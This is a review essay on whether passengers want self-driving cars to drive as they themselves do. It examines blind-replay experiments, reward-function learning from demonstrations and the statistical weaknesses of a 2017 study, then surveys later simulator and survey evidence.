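# Do people want a self-driving car to drive as they do? Passenger preferences and the learning of driving objectives

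## Driving style, reward functions and the argument for copying the user

Traffic law and the need to avoid collisions leave many choices to a self-driving car's software, such as how much room to leave behind the car ahead, how early to brake for a red light, and how quickly to take a bend. Together these choices make up a driving style. One common proposal is to record how the car's user drives and train the car to do the same. This assumes that people want to be driven as they drive. Several experiments have found that many do not, and that as passengers they prefer a gentler style than their own, though results from some studies and some groups of drivers suggest the opposite. In this research, "passenger" means anyone the car is driving, including the person in the driver's seat while the system is in control.

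Suppose a commuter has for years driven to work on the motorway at 120 km/h, comfortably following about 33 metres, or one second, behind the car ahead. She then buys a car that drives itself on the motorway. It keeps the same distance, and she finds herself pressing her right foot against the floor. She may get used to it, but if she does not, the car will have copied her driving perfectly and still not drive the way she wants.

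### Style, skill and safety

*A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) defines a driving style as a "habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a driver or a group of drivers. Because a style is habitual, braking late at every junction is evidence of one, while a single hard stop for a child in the road is not. Many older definitions also implied that the driver consciously chooses the style, but Sagberg and colleagues drop that condition. On their account, a behaviour becomes a habit because it keeps turning out well, whether or not the driver chose it.

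Researchers most often place driving styles on a scale from aggressive (smaller gaps, higher speeds, harder manoeuvres) to defensive (larger margins). In most work on automated cars, "aggressive" does not imply anger. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* (Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2017) instead uses "intense" and "calm" to avoid suggesting anger.

Driving style is how a person usually drives, as distinct from skill, which is what she is able to do. A rally driver may be highly skilled and still leave a long gap to the car ahead on an ordinary trip. But a beginner may follow too closely because she has not learned to judge distance, so Sagberg and colleagues treat skill as one of the things that shape style.

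Style also differs from safety, though the two are connected among human drivers. West and colleagues, whose study Sagberg and colleagues review, found correlations of 0.37 to 0.47 between 48 drivers' observed motorway speed and the crashes they reported. According to a meta-analysis in the same review, defensive-driving courses cut professional drivers' crash risk by about 20 per cent. In an automated car, engineers can partly separate style from safety by setting a minimum gap that the car must always keep and letting style vary above it. Gaps of two and three seconds may both exceed the minimum and still feel quite different to the passenger. For an automated car, then, style means the choice among ways of driving that are all safe enough.

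### How researchers measure style

Most measures are calculated directly from the car's recorded motion. The time gap, which much of the literature calls time headway, is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed, in seconds. It is more informative than distance alone, because 33 metres is one second at 120 km/h and four seconds at 30 km/h. Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A driver who eases onto the brake and one who stamps on it may reach the same deceleration, but stamping produces far more jerk.

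Junctions and bends need their own measures of driving style. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, first presented in 2017, that recorded each driver's top speed in turns and braking distance, meaning how far from the junction the driver begins to brake. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) examines sideways acceleration and how far drivers cut towards the inside of curves on rural roads. Its "passive" automated style was based on the 15th percentile of real drivers' values and its "sportive" style on the 85th, which gave sideways acceleration limits of 3.9 and 5.7 metres per second squared respectively.

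In a simulator study by Itkonen and colleagues, drivers who kept short time gaps also accelerated harder and produced more jerk. Using only the pedals, 15 people followed a car for roughly 30 kilometres while it moved between speeds of 10, 30, 50 and 80 km/h in every possible order. A single underlying dimension accounted for 91 per cent of the variation between drivers in time gap, acceleration and jerk. The three are linked because a driver close behind must match each change of speed almost at once, while one further back can let the gap absorb it. Drivers' positions on this dimension had almost no relation to their reported driving experience, which suggests that it reflects habit more than skill. However, the sample was small, the simulator's seat did not move, and the finding covers only following another car in a straight line.

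To compare whole styles, researchers usually combine such measures into one number. Basu and colleagues standardized each measure across participants and reversed the sign where a high value means aggressive driving, as it does for speed. They then averaged the measures within each driving task, and averaged the tasks. If a driver's time gap is one standard deviation below the group's average and her speed in turns is half a standard deviation above it, the two measures count as −1 and −0.5, and her defensiveness score on the pair is −0.75. The score is relative to the group, and it gives every measure the same importance, although a passenger may care about some more than others.

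The type of road also matters. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving Like Yourself* that 80 km/h is aggressive on a city street and conservative on a motorway. They had 50 people drive the same four simulated routes repeatedly, scaled the candidate measures separately for each route, and kept the ten that differed most between drivers. They also compare the full spread of a driver's behaviour with that of another driver or a model. An average would hide the difference between someone who always leaves a two-second gap and someone who alternates between one and three seconds.

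### One person, three styles

Even for a single user, a car could copy at least three driving styles. Her own style is the one researchers measure from her driving. Her perceived own style is the one she believes is hers. Her preferred style is the one she rates highest, or chooses, when she is being driven.

How the commuter drives, how she thinks she drives and how she wants to be driven can all differ. Her car's records show that she keeps a time gap of one second to the car ahead. After several automated rides, she picks one with a gap of a second and a half as most like her own driving, and one with a gap of two seconds as the ride she would want every day. A car that copied her recorded driving would follow too closely for her, and so would a car that she set up by describing how she drives.

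Experimenters can use a blind replay to separate a person's actual driving style from the style they think they have and the style they prefer. They play the person's recorded driving back as automated driving without saying whose it is. Basu and colleagues used this method in 2017. Earlier work by West and colleagues had given reason to expect actual and perceived styles to differ. Drivers' self-reports agreed fairly well with observers about speed, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65, but less well about carefulness, at 0.38.

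### From demonstrations to a reward function

A demonstration is a recording of human driving used as training data. The most direct way to use one is to train a model to imitate it. *NDST* (2024), short for neural driving style transfer, starts with a baseline model that drives in no particular person's style. It then freezes that model and trains a small additional block for each driver to reproduce that driver's recorded actions.

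The other route passes through a reward function, a formula that scores each possible way of driving so that the car can choose the one with the highest score. It is typically a weighted sum of features. For the commuter's time gap two features are enough:

score = −(*w*₁ × closeness) − (*w*₂ × delay)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each feature counts. In this example, closeness is one divided by the time gap, and delay is the time gap, since a car that follows two seconds behind arrives two seconds later. If both weights are 1, a gap of half a second scores −2.5, one second scores −2 and two seconds scores −2.5, so the car follows at one second. If the weight on closeness rises to 4, one second scores −5, two seconds scores −4 and four seconds scores −5, so the car follows at two seconds.

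Real systems have more terms. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds up weighted scores for safety, efficiency and comfort. The safety term checks that the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changed course or speed) stays above a threshold. The efficiency term falls as the car's speed moves away from a desired speed, and the comfort term checks that steering and acceleration stay within limits. When the user's instruction calls for a more aggressive style, the system raises the desired speed and the weight on efficiency.

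Engineers can set the weights by hand, but *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* describes hand-tuning as slow, with results that typically perform poorly and do not carry over to new situations, whereas an expert can demonstrate what is wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning turns such demonstrations into weights by estimating the reward function under which the observed behaviour would be a good choice. Under the formula above, the commuter's one-second gap would imply that closeness and delay matter equally to her.

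A preference model is a statistical model that uses people's judgements to predict which of two or more rides a person will prefer. The commuter tries a ride at one second and a ride at two, says which she liked better, and does the same for many other pairs. If she reliably favours two seconds, the weight on closeness comes out four times as large as the weight on delay. The formula is the same one that describes her driving, but these weights describe her as a passenger, and anyone designing the car has to decide which set it should use.

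### The argument for copying the user

The case for using the driver's weights has three premises:

1. A person's driving shows the trade-offs that the person makes at the wheel.
2. People want the same trade-offs when they are being driven.
3. The car should follow the trade-offs that its passenger wants.

So the car should learn its reward from the user's own driving.

Engineers seldom state the claim that people want the same trade-offs as passengers and as drivers. Haselberger and colleagues call it the dominant presumption, "albeit not explicitly stated", and Basu and colleagues find the same assumption in the earlier work that used inverse reinforcement learning to identify a user's style. The wording of some papers reveals it. Gu, Dolan and Lee (2016), in *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that learns "passengers' individual driving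 styles", but its data are manoeuvres that people demonstrated as drivers. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022), which designs a personalised cruise control, treats users' demonstrations as giving direct insight into their driving preferences.

Newer work has built the assumption into its measures of success. Dong and colleagues score a personalised model by how closely its behaviour matches the target driver's. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) justifies personalisation by trust and the feeling of safety, but the result it reports is better alignment with human demonstrations. Neither measure would show whether a passenger disliked the ride. Wang and colleagues ran user studies and report that people could recognise each driver's own style in the car's behaviour. That is good evidence that the copying worked, but people can recognise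 a style without wanting to ride with it.

*MAVERIC* (2023) relies on a weaker assumption, that a user's own driving style helps to predict the style they prefer, alongside personality and other factors. Its system learns the user's style and then adjusts how aggressive the car is. The assumption could hold even if hardly anyone wanted an exact copy of their own driving. If every passenger wanted a time gap one second longer than their own, their own gap would perfectly predict the one they preferred, but a car that copied it would suit none of them.

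The full-strength assumption is attractive all the same, and not only because it is convenient. Haselberger and colleagues note that passengers can feel insecure in a technically safe car when its style differs from theirs, and that people often trust their own skill more than the vehicle's. A car that brakes where the commuter would have braked does not surprise her. Basu and colleagues mention the everyday expression "back-seat driving", which suggests that passengers want the driver to do what they themselves would do. (It is weaker evidence than it looks, since a back-seat driver may well be asking for more caution than she shows at the wheel.)

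Demonstrations are also easy to collect. The commuter produces them every time she drives to work, without answering any questions, and a system may not need many. The personalised cruise control study predicted drivers' styles with 85.7 per cent accuracy from fewer than ten episodes of car-following, by comparing each new driver with groups of drivers it had already modelled. Today's cars usually offer a few preset modes instead, such as "sport", "comfort" and "eco", which Wang and colleagues consider too coarse to capture what individual passengers want.

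The premises may be false, however, even if driving data are easy to collect. The commuter may keep a one-second gap because she cares about arriving early. She may equally keep it because other cars cut in when she leaves more room, or because she fell into the habit years ago and never reconsidered it. In either of those last two cases, her driving is a poor record even of what she values when she drives. She may also want a different gap when the car is driving, and her driving records contain no observations of her as a passenger.

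## The 2017 experiment on own, perceived and preferred style

Basu and colleagues ran their blind-replay experiment with 15 students in a driving simulator. They expected people to prefer a style significantly different from their own but did not specify in which direction. On average, the participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. The participants also tended to believe, often wrongly, that the style they preferred was their own.

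### Recording the participants' own style

The participants were undergraduate and graduate students with driving licences. Twelve were aged 18 to 24 and three were 30 or 31. The group had an average of about five and a half years' driving experience. Before the study, participants rated themselves on several seven-point scales, including one from conservative (1) to adventurous (7). The average on that scale was 3.6, and only one participant considered himself conservative. The researchers never used the phrase "driving style" with participants, to avoid revealing what they were testing.

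The simulator consisted of a classroom projection screen and a table with a steering wheel and pedals, and it gave no sensation of motion. After five to ten minutes of practice, each participant spent 15 to 20 minutes driving a 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway between two cars. The researchers asked participants to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually did.

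Afterwards, participants rated how closely the drive resembled their daily driving, from −3 to +3. The most common answer was +1, and four people gave +2. One person gave −2 and complained that the simulator did not move. Several others had trouble with the steering or the brakes, and those with a year or less of driving experience could not use the simulator properly. In this experiment, "own style" therefore means the way a student drove with unfamiliar controls after a few minutes' practice. Because hard braking in the simulator did not throw anybody forward, participants may have driven harder than usual and also minded hard driving less when they were passengers.

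### Disguising the replay

The participants returned on a later date and rode as passengers through four test tasks, which the researchers had made by combining six of the 14 tasks. For each test task they experienced four driving styles in random order: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers had prepared the aggressive and defensive styles from recorded demonstrations.

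The blind replay works only if people cannot recognise their own recording from quirks of the equipment. Some pilot participants did recognise theirs, including one who remembered pressing a tight brake too early and having to stop at the junction. Basu and colleagues therefore changed the brake stiffness and the steering sensitivity. They kept the route and traffic conditions but replaced the scenery and the other cars, and reordered the tasks.

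They also smoothed the recordings with a filter that reduced how much the car wandered from side to side in its lane but left its distance from other cars unchanged. In the published example, the sideways variance fell by 15 per cent. A steadier replay should, if anything, have made people like their own style more, so the smoothing is unlikely to explain why many preferred another. It may help explain why many failed to recognise their own driving, since some of the wandering could have been part of how they drove. The researchers smoothed only the expressway stretches, so any clumsy braking or steering on city streets remained in the replay.

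After riding through a task in all four styles, participants rated each style from one to seven for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The style rated highest for everyday use counted as the preferred style, and the one rated highest for similarity counted as the perceived own style.

To compare these choices, Basu and colleagues gave every style a defensiveness score on each task, using the averaging method described in the previous section. The table shows the measures, which differed by task. A score of zero is the participants' average, and higher scores are more defensive.

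| Task | Situation | Measures in the score | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Preferred style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car ahead slows; change lanes, then move back | Five gaps to other cars, in distance or time | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive on average; not significant |
| 2 | The same, with a fast car approaching in the next lane and steady traffic to merge back into | Four gaps to other cars, in distance or time | −0.89 | 1.33 | More defensive; significant |
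| 3 | Approach a stop light, then turn left | Five measures of braking and speed | −1.82 | 0.77 | More defensive; significant |
| 4 | Approach a green light and turn right without stopping | Two speeds | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

Across the four tasks, 13 of the 15 participants had average scores between those of the two prepared cars. The other two were more defensive than the defensive car.

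### What the participants chose

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The other six gave their own replay the top rating, alone or in a tie, on every task, so a car that copied their driving would have suited them as well as any other style tested.

Basu and colleagues then compared the defensiveness score of each participant's preferred style with that of their own style on the same task. Across all tasks, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive (t = −2.58, p = .0121; the minus sign means that own styles scored lower). If there were no real difference and the test's assumptions held, a gap at least this large would arise about 1.2 per cent of the time. When the tasks were analysed separately, the effect was significant only on tasks 2 and 3.

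Depending on the task, between 46 and 67 per cent of participants (seven to ten of the 15) failed to identify their own driving style. This was somewhat better than chance, since random guessing among four styles would have produced about 11 failures. Yet on each task between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. In the defensiveness scores, perceived own style likewise correlated more strongly with preferred style (.86) than with actual own style (.40). In a later replay study, Haselberger and colleagues also found that drivers misjudged their own style, and that they gave it mediocre ratings.

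Basu and colleagues conclude that users want a car to drive the way they think they drive. This conclusion covers both what people prefer and why they prefer it, but the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

### Sixty data points from fifteen people

The main test pools about 60 choices, four from each participant, and treats them as independent. But someone who likes a large gap on one expressway task will probably like one on the next, so a second choice from the same person adds less information than a choice from someone new.

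Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with ten rats in two groups, with each rat tested on three days. Treating the 30 results as independent gives p = .045, just below the usual .05 threshold for significance. With the same t value and the correct count of ten rats, p is .069. A researcher who measures one person's height ten times learns no more about how tall other people are than one who measures it once.

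A proper reanalysis would need each participant's answers, but a rough calculation shows how much could change. If t stayed at 2.58 and the test counted 15 people, p would rise from .012 to about .02. However, t itself would probably shrink. Suppose that the four differences from one person (preferred score minus own score on each task) correlate with one another at a value *r*. The uncertainty in the average is then larger than the pooled test assumes, by a factor of

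√(1 + 3*r*)

If *r* is 0.3, which Lazic describes as a modest correlation, the factor is about 1.38. *t* then falls to 1.87 and *p* rises to about .08, which most researchers would not call significant. This calculation overcorrects a little because it ignores differences between the tasks. Everyone rode through all four, so an analysis by person would remove that variation and recover some precision. The published *p*-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the summary figures are not enough to work out by how much.

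A smaller problem is that when a participant gave the top rating to several styles, Basu and colleagues counted each of them as a data point, so someone who could not decide between two rides had more influence on the result than someone with a single favourite. The number of data points also seems to vary slightly between tests, since the reported degrees of freedom range from 56 to 60, and the paper does not explain why.

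The results for single tasks may be more reliable than the pooled result. If the researchers tested each task separately, each participant counted about once in each test, so repeated choices by the same person were not a problem. The significant effects on tasks 2 and 3 would then be the study's best evidence that people prefer a gentler style. However, the paper gives no p-values for them, and running four tests raises the chance of a false positive.

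The percentages also suggest that the same people kept choosing styles other than their own. On one task, ten of the 15 participants failed to identify their own style, yet at least 12 of the 15 preferred the style they believed was theirs. Ties aside, at least seven of the ten must therefore have preferred a style that was not their own. Across all the tasks, only nine participants ever did so. The average shift may therefore come from a group who often wanted something different, alongside six who were content with their own driving.

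In her doctoral thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) calls the experiment a "preliminary proof of concept", which seems fair for a sample of this size. In her abstract, she states more boldly that people do not want their autonomous cars to drive like them. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) warn in *Crisis Ahead?* that user studies of people and robots may be hard to replicate, as many findings about human behaviour have been. Later evidence is therefore important, including other replays and the survey of 352 people that Galoustian (2021) describes in *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*.

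### The best of four rides

Participants could choose only among the four rides they were given. Suppose the commuter, who keeps a one-second gap but would like two, has to choose among gaps of half a second, one second, 2.5 seconds and four seconds. She picks 2.5 seconds, so the experimenter correctly records that she wants a longer gap than she keeps, but puts the difference at 1.5 seconds instead of one. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned only which of their options people liked best.

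The limited choice matters most on task 1, where even the researchers' defensive car scored −0.22, slightly more aggressive than the participants' average. Several participants had driven more defensively than this car but still preferred it to their own replay. This is why the average preference on this task was more aggressive than people's own style. A participant who wanted an even gentler ride than her own could have found one only if the other participant's recording happened to be gentler.

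Even so, the comments on task 1 suggest that some participants found their own driving too cautious. One, watching a replay of their own drive, said "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Two others made similar comments about their own lane changes. These participants did not want more caution in every situation, and at least one had misjudged how much room they left while driving.

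The difference between preferred and own style varied significantly from task to task (F = 4.13, p = .0101), from which Basu and colleagues infer that preferences depend on the driving context. But the choice of prepared cars also varied. Their defensiveness scores were only 0.55 apart on task 1 and between 2.2 and 2.6 apart on the others, so people with the same taste throughout could still have shown a different pattern on task 1. Task 4 is better evidence for an effect of context, because the prepared cars differed widely in defensiveness there and participants still showed no significant preference for gentler driving. However, the score for that task covers only two speeds, so it would not reflect a preference for how a car braked.

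Even if the four options influenced the overall result, random choice among them does not explain it. The two prepared cars' scores average about −0.3 over the four tasks, and the other participant's style should average about zero, so someone who chose at random would, on average, have got a ride slightly more aggressive than her own. The participants instead chose, on average, a less aggressive ride than their own.

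The quality of the driving is harder to rule out. Whoever demonstrated the prepared styles had presumably spent more time with the simulator than the participants, who had practised for ten minutes at most, so the defensive ride may have been better driven as well as gentler. This matters particularly for task 3, one of the two tasks with a significant effect. It involved braking for a light on a city street, where the researchers had not smoothed the recordings. A participant who disliked her own jerky stop might have been happy with an equally late stop by a more practised driver.

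The fourth style, another participant's driving, offers a way to check this because both drivers were equally unpractised. Comparing the two is fairer than comparing a participant's own driving with a prepared car's. If people usually chose the more defensive of the two, skill with the simulator would be a poor explanation for their preference. Basu and colleagues do not report how often participants chose the other participant's style, or whether it was gentler than their own when they did.

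### Whether people found their own driving too aggressive

Participants rated comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity, but did not say that their own driving was too aggressive. The researchers calculated defensiveness afterwards from gaps, speeds and braking distances. The rides people liked tended to score higher on that scale, though this does not show that people liked them because they were more defensive.

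Suppose a participant prefers the defensive car because it stays in the middle of its lane. Her choice raises the average defensiveness of the preferred styles, although she may not mind short gaps. Basu and colleagues note that a few participants did consider aspects of the driving that the score left out.

The paper does not report the comfort and safety ratings, which could have narrowed down the explanation. If people preferred the rides they rated as safest, a car might satisfy them by leaving more room. If comfort mattered more, braking earlier and more smoothly might be enough, even with the same gap. The difference matters for turning the finding into a reward function, because the gap and braking are different features with separate weights.

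### Two readings of the link between perceived and preferred style

The correlation of .86 between perceived own style and preferred style would be clearly significant even with only 15 independent data points. The correlation of .40 between perceived and actual own style is much less certain. With 15 independent points, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −.14 to .76, so people's knowledge of their own style could be anything from absent to fairly good.

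The correlation of .86 is partly due to how it was measured. Participants chose both styles from the same four rides, so the two scores were identical whenever someone gave the same ride the top rating on both questions. Most people did this on every task, which made a high correlation almost inevitable. This leaves open the more important question of why people kept choosing the same ride for both.

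One explanation is that self-image shapes which rides people like. The commuter thinks of herself as a considerate driver who leaves plenty of room, so a ride that fits this picture feels familiar and trustworthy, and she likes it. The conclusion that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive implies that self-image comes first. In related research, the University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* reports that riders felt least safe when they scored highly on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability but the car scored lower. This might mean that people want a car to resemble them, or only that conscientious people want a conscientious driver. Personality is also different from driving style.

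The other explanation is that the commuter's preference shapes her judgment of similarity, rather than the reverse. She enjoys a ride, and because she thinks of herself as a good driver, she tells the interviewer that it was very similar to her own driving.

People do something similar with their own faces. Scientific American's *Think You're Good-Looking?* describes how Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch photographed students and, two to four weeks later, asked them to find their real face among eleven images. The other images blended the student's face to varying degrees with either a very attractive face or an unattractive one. *Magic cosmetic fillers*, a later study of how people recognise their own faces, reports that participants were more likely to recognise a more attractive version as their own. If people can flatter themselves about a face they see every day, they can probably also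 be wrong about their braking distance, which they have hardly ever observed from the passenger seat.

The two explanations have different consequences for a designer. If self-image shapes liking, the commuter could set up her car by describing how she believes she drives, and the description would be useful because it differs from her driving records. If people instead call whatever style they like their own, a description she gives before any ride may be of little use. Asking her after several rides which was most like her own driving would work, but only because her answer would indirectly show which she preferred.

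Basu and colleagues already had some of the data for a first test of whether self-image shapes preference. Their participants rated themselves from conservative to adventurous before they drove or rode, so the rides could not have influenced their answers. If self-image does shape preference, those who called themselves more conservative should have preferred more defensive rides, even after allowing for how they drove. The paper does not report this comparison, and 15 people would have been too few for a conclusive result.

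A larger experiment could separate the explanations by varying what people believe and what they like independently. The researchers would record each participant's driving and then, as Epley and Whitchurch did, wait a few weeks. They would then prepare replays ranging in small steps from much harder than the participant's own driving to much gentler, which would also avoid the problem of having only four options.

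To vary what participants believe, the researchers would show everyone the same kind of ride, for instance one slightly gentler than their own. They would tell a randomly chosen half that it was a recording of their own driving and the other half that it was a stranger's. If self-image shapes liking, the first group should find that the ride fits their picture of themselves better, and they should like it more. If people merely claim the rides they like as their own, the label should not affect how much they like the ride. Participants might rate a ride highly out of pride once they hear it is theirs, so it would be better to also let them choose a style for a long second trip.

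To change how much participants like a ride without changing the driving, the researchers would make some rides more pleasant, for example with a quieter cabin or a more comfortable seat. They would then ask only how similar the driving was to the participant's own. If people call what they like their own, they should find the driving in the quieter car more like theirs, even though the car keeps the same gaps and brakes at the same points. If people instead like driving that matches their self-image, a quieter cabin should not affect the answer. Both effects could be real, and their relative sizes would then indicate how much a designer could learn from asking people how they drive.

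## Later tests of whether people want their own style

Since 2017, other researchers have asked the same question in better simulators, in a survey and on a real motorway. In most of these studies, many participants wanted a driving style other than their own, usually a gentler one. In a few, a person's own style did at least as well as the alternatives. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, still describe the research as inconclusive on whether drivers want an automated car to drive as they do.

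### A replay of the steering alone

The rural-road study by Haselberger and colleagues is a close successor to the 2017 experiment. They used a complete car cabin on a moving platform, so passengers could feel each bend. Ten of the 42 participants stopped early because of motion sickness, and the remaining 32 had an average age of 29. The route was five kilometres long, with more than 30 curves and four oncoming trucks.

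Participants first steered the route themselves, supposedly to get to know it, while the researchers secretly recorded their path. A computer controlled the speed during these drives, so the replay reproduced each participant's line through the bends and reaction to the trucks, but not their preferred speed or how late they liked to brake. Participants then rode with four styles in random order: their own replay, the passive and sportive styles described earlier, and a style that kept to the middle of the lane. They experienced each style once in dry weather and once in rain.

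On a ten-point scale, comfort ratings averaged 8.40 for the passive style, 7.92 for lane-centring, 7.06 for the replay and 5.80 for the sportive style. The replay was significantly less comfortable than the passive ride and significantly more comfortable than the sportive one. Satisfaction ratings followed the same order. The disguise mostly worked, as only 18 per cent of participants said at the end that they had clearly recognised their own driving, and 23 per cent had noticed no resemblance.

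Comfort ratings varied much more for the replay than for the passive ride, with standard deviations of 2.46 and 1.41. Some of this variation was inevitable because everyone's replay was different, but it also suggests that some people were quite happy with their own steering, which the average doesn't show. Haselberger and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption holds for some of their participants but not for most.

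The passive car's lower limit on sideways acceleration also made it take bends more slowly. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from its speed, which participants could not choose in their own drives.

### A gentler ride or a steadier one

The lane-centring result is harder to explain as a preference for gentle driving. That style used the average of real drivers' acceleration limits, so it was not especially defensive, and it did not move aside for trucks. Yet it scored higher than the replay of people's own steering. The researchers do not report the difference in comfort as significant, but some of the differences in trust were. Participants considered the lane-centring car more reliable than the replay (4.16 against 3.74 out of five) and were more convinced that its developers took their well-being seriously (4.07 against 3.61).

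One possible reason is that people do not steer very precisely, and an exact replay copies this imprecision along with their style. A driver keeps her car in its lane by making many small corrections, some of them late or too large. She hardly notices them while driving because she is making them, but as a passenger she feels them as small sideways pushes that she did not expect. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator before, which probably made their steering less steady than usual.

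Peng's thesis on comfort in automated cars offers some support for this explanation. Making the car's speed more like the user's appeared to improve comfort, but making its sideways jerk more like the user's could reduce comfort. People may therefore like some of their own driving choices but dislike how roughly they carry them out.

However, people sometimes approve of a replay of their own driving even when it is rough. Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, compared participants' own recorded driving with several artificial styles. The recordings received the most approval even though they had the most lateral jerk, at 0.64 metres per second cubed against 0.23 to 0.41 for the artificial styles.

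Steering noise plausibly explains part of Haselberger and colleagues' result, but this is unproven. A direct test would remove the small steering corrections from each recording while keeping the driver's general line through the bends. If the smoothed replay scored as well as the lane-centring car, the noise would have been the problem, and engineers could copy a user's style by smoothing the recording. If it still scored well below a gentler ride, they would need to change the style itself.

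### Studies in which people liked their own driving

Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of copying the user. They recruited 24 drivers aged 23 to 87 and analysed data from 23. In a moving simulator, each participant drove through towns and countryside with sharp bends, parked cars and roadworks, but no moving traffic. They later rode in a car that replayed their own speed and steering, though they did not know this. They also rode in a slower car and a faster one, which the researchers had modelled on 35 earlier drivers. At each beep, participants pressed one button if they found the car's behaviour safe, natural or comfortable, and another if they did not.

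The replay received an average of 0.697 approving presses per road situation, significantly more than the faster car's 0.563. The faster car averaged only about 76 km/h, compared with 74 for the replays, so a general dislike of speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants may well have benefited from a car that took each stretch of road at the speed they would have chosen.

The replay received more approval than the slower car, which averaged 67 km/h, but the difference was not significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.256 in favour of the replay to 0.044 in favour of the slower car. The data are therefore compatible with either a sizeable preference for one's own driving or no preference.

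The slower car also drove closer to the edge of the road, kerbs and parked cars, so it was not gentler in every respect. In towns it received about twice as many disapproving presses as the replay (0.244 against 0.120). No ride offered participants both a low speed and plenty of room at the side. The study also does not show whether people prefer lane-centring to their own steering. The researchers included a lane-centring car, but it could not steer around obstacles. They excluded it from the main comparison because its route left out the parked cars and roadworks.

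On sharp country bends, however, the results agree with those of Haselberger and colleagues. The slower and faster cars, which both cut corners as human drivers do, drew more disapproval as the bends tightened, but the lane-centring car did not.

Earlier research at the German Aerospace Center also found that people preferred their own style, at least for overtaking. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017), 43 people who had been told to drive at 120 km/h overtook slower vehicles on a simulated two-lane motorway. An algorithm grouped their manoeuvres, which gave four typical styles. Of the 43 people, 35 returned to compare these styles with their own through best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and the worst option from a set.

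Many participants liked their own style, but not all did, and not in every situation. Some of the typical styles also pleased the great majority. Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) appear to report the same pair of experiments in *Should my car drive as I do?*, but they put the result more favourably, saying that most drivers preferred "their driving style or a similar one". This supports copying less than it seems to, because if "similar" means the typical style closest to the driver's own, two of the five options count as a success, and people choosing at random would pick one of them 40 per cent of the time. The result also doesn't show whether drivers need a personal copy or would be just as happy with a well-chosen preset.

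Griesche and colleagues also report that every participant disliked styles with small safety margins and high acceleration. The typical styles came from the participants' own manoeuvres, so at least one participant must have driven roughly that way. Unless all who did were among the eight who did not return, at least one participant disliked their own way of driving when they were a passenger.

### Older drivers who preferred a faster car

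In a study by Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018), 20 younger and 20 older drivers rode in a simulator that replayed their own driving and other people's. According to a summary by Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, drivers aged 25 to 45 found their own style more comfortable, while those over 60 were more positive about other people's. The unfamiliar styles that the older group preferred tended to be faster than their own, which suggests that passengers do not always want more caution.

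A likely explanation is that the older participants' driving reflected their limits as well as their wishes. Someone who reacts more slowly than she used to may slow down early for a junction to give herself time to look. A car with good sensors does not need that time, and as a passenger she may find the early slowing tedious. Her driving then does not show the trade-off she would choose if she could still react as fast as before, so the first premise of the argument for copying fails in her case.

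The pattern may not hold for all older and younger people. *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) cites one study in which younger drivers preferred a defensive style and rejected their own more strongly than any other. In another, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive automated one. The first result conflicts with the findings of Hartwich and colleagues, and age alone cannot explain why. The second does not really contradict them, since an older driver may want a car that drives somewhat faster than she does, but not aggressively.

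### Asking people what they want

Participants in these replay studies could choose only among the rides that researchers had prepared, a restriction that surveys do not have. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian report the survey of 352 people that Galoustian described. They recruited respondents through social media, the website PollPool and university emails. Respondents answered questions about their own driving, including speed, lane changes and following distance, and then similar questions about a self-driving car with them as passengers.

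Craig and Nojoumian scored each cautious answer 0, each moderate answer 0.5 and each aggressive answer 1. For example, someone who usually drove within five miles per hour of the limit on the highway scored 0.5 for speed. The researchers averaged the scores separately for six questions about the person's own driving and six matching questions about the car the person wanted. The mean was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the car they wanted.

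This difference of 0.101 is fairly modest. Moving one answer by one step, such as from aggressive to moderate, changes the score by 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083. The average respondent therefore wanted a car roughly one step more cautious than she was on one of the six questions.

Craig and Nojoumian used a Mann-Whitney test, which was the wrong choice because it is meant for scores from two separate groups of people, and here every respondent supplied both scores. The mistake does not threaten the main result, because the published standard deviations, 0.147 and 0.191, limit how uncertain the average difference can be. Even if the people who drove most aggressively had wanted the most cautious cars, which would make the uncertainty as large as possible, the difference would still be more than five standard errors from zero.

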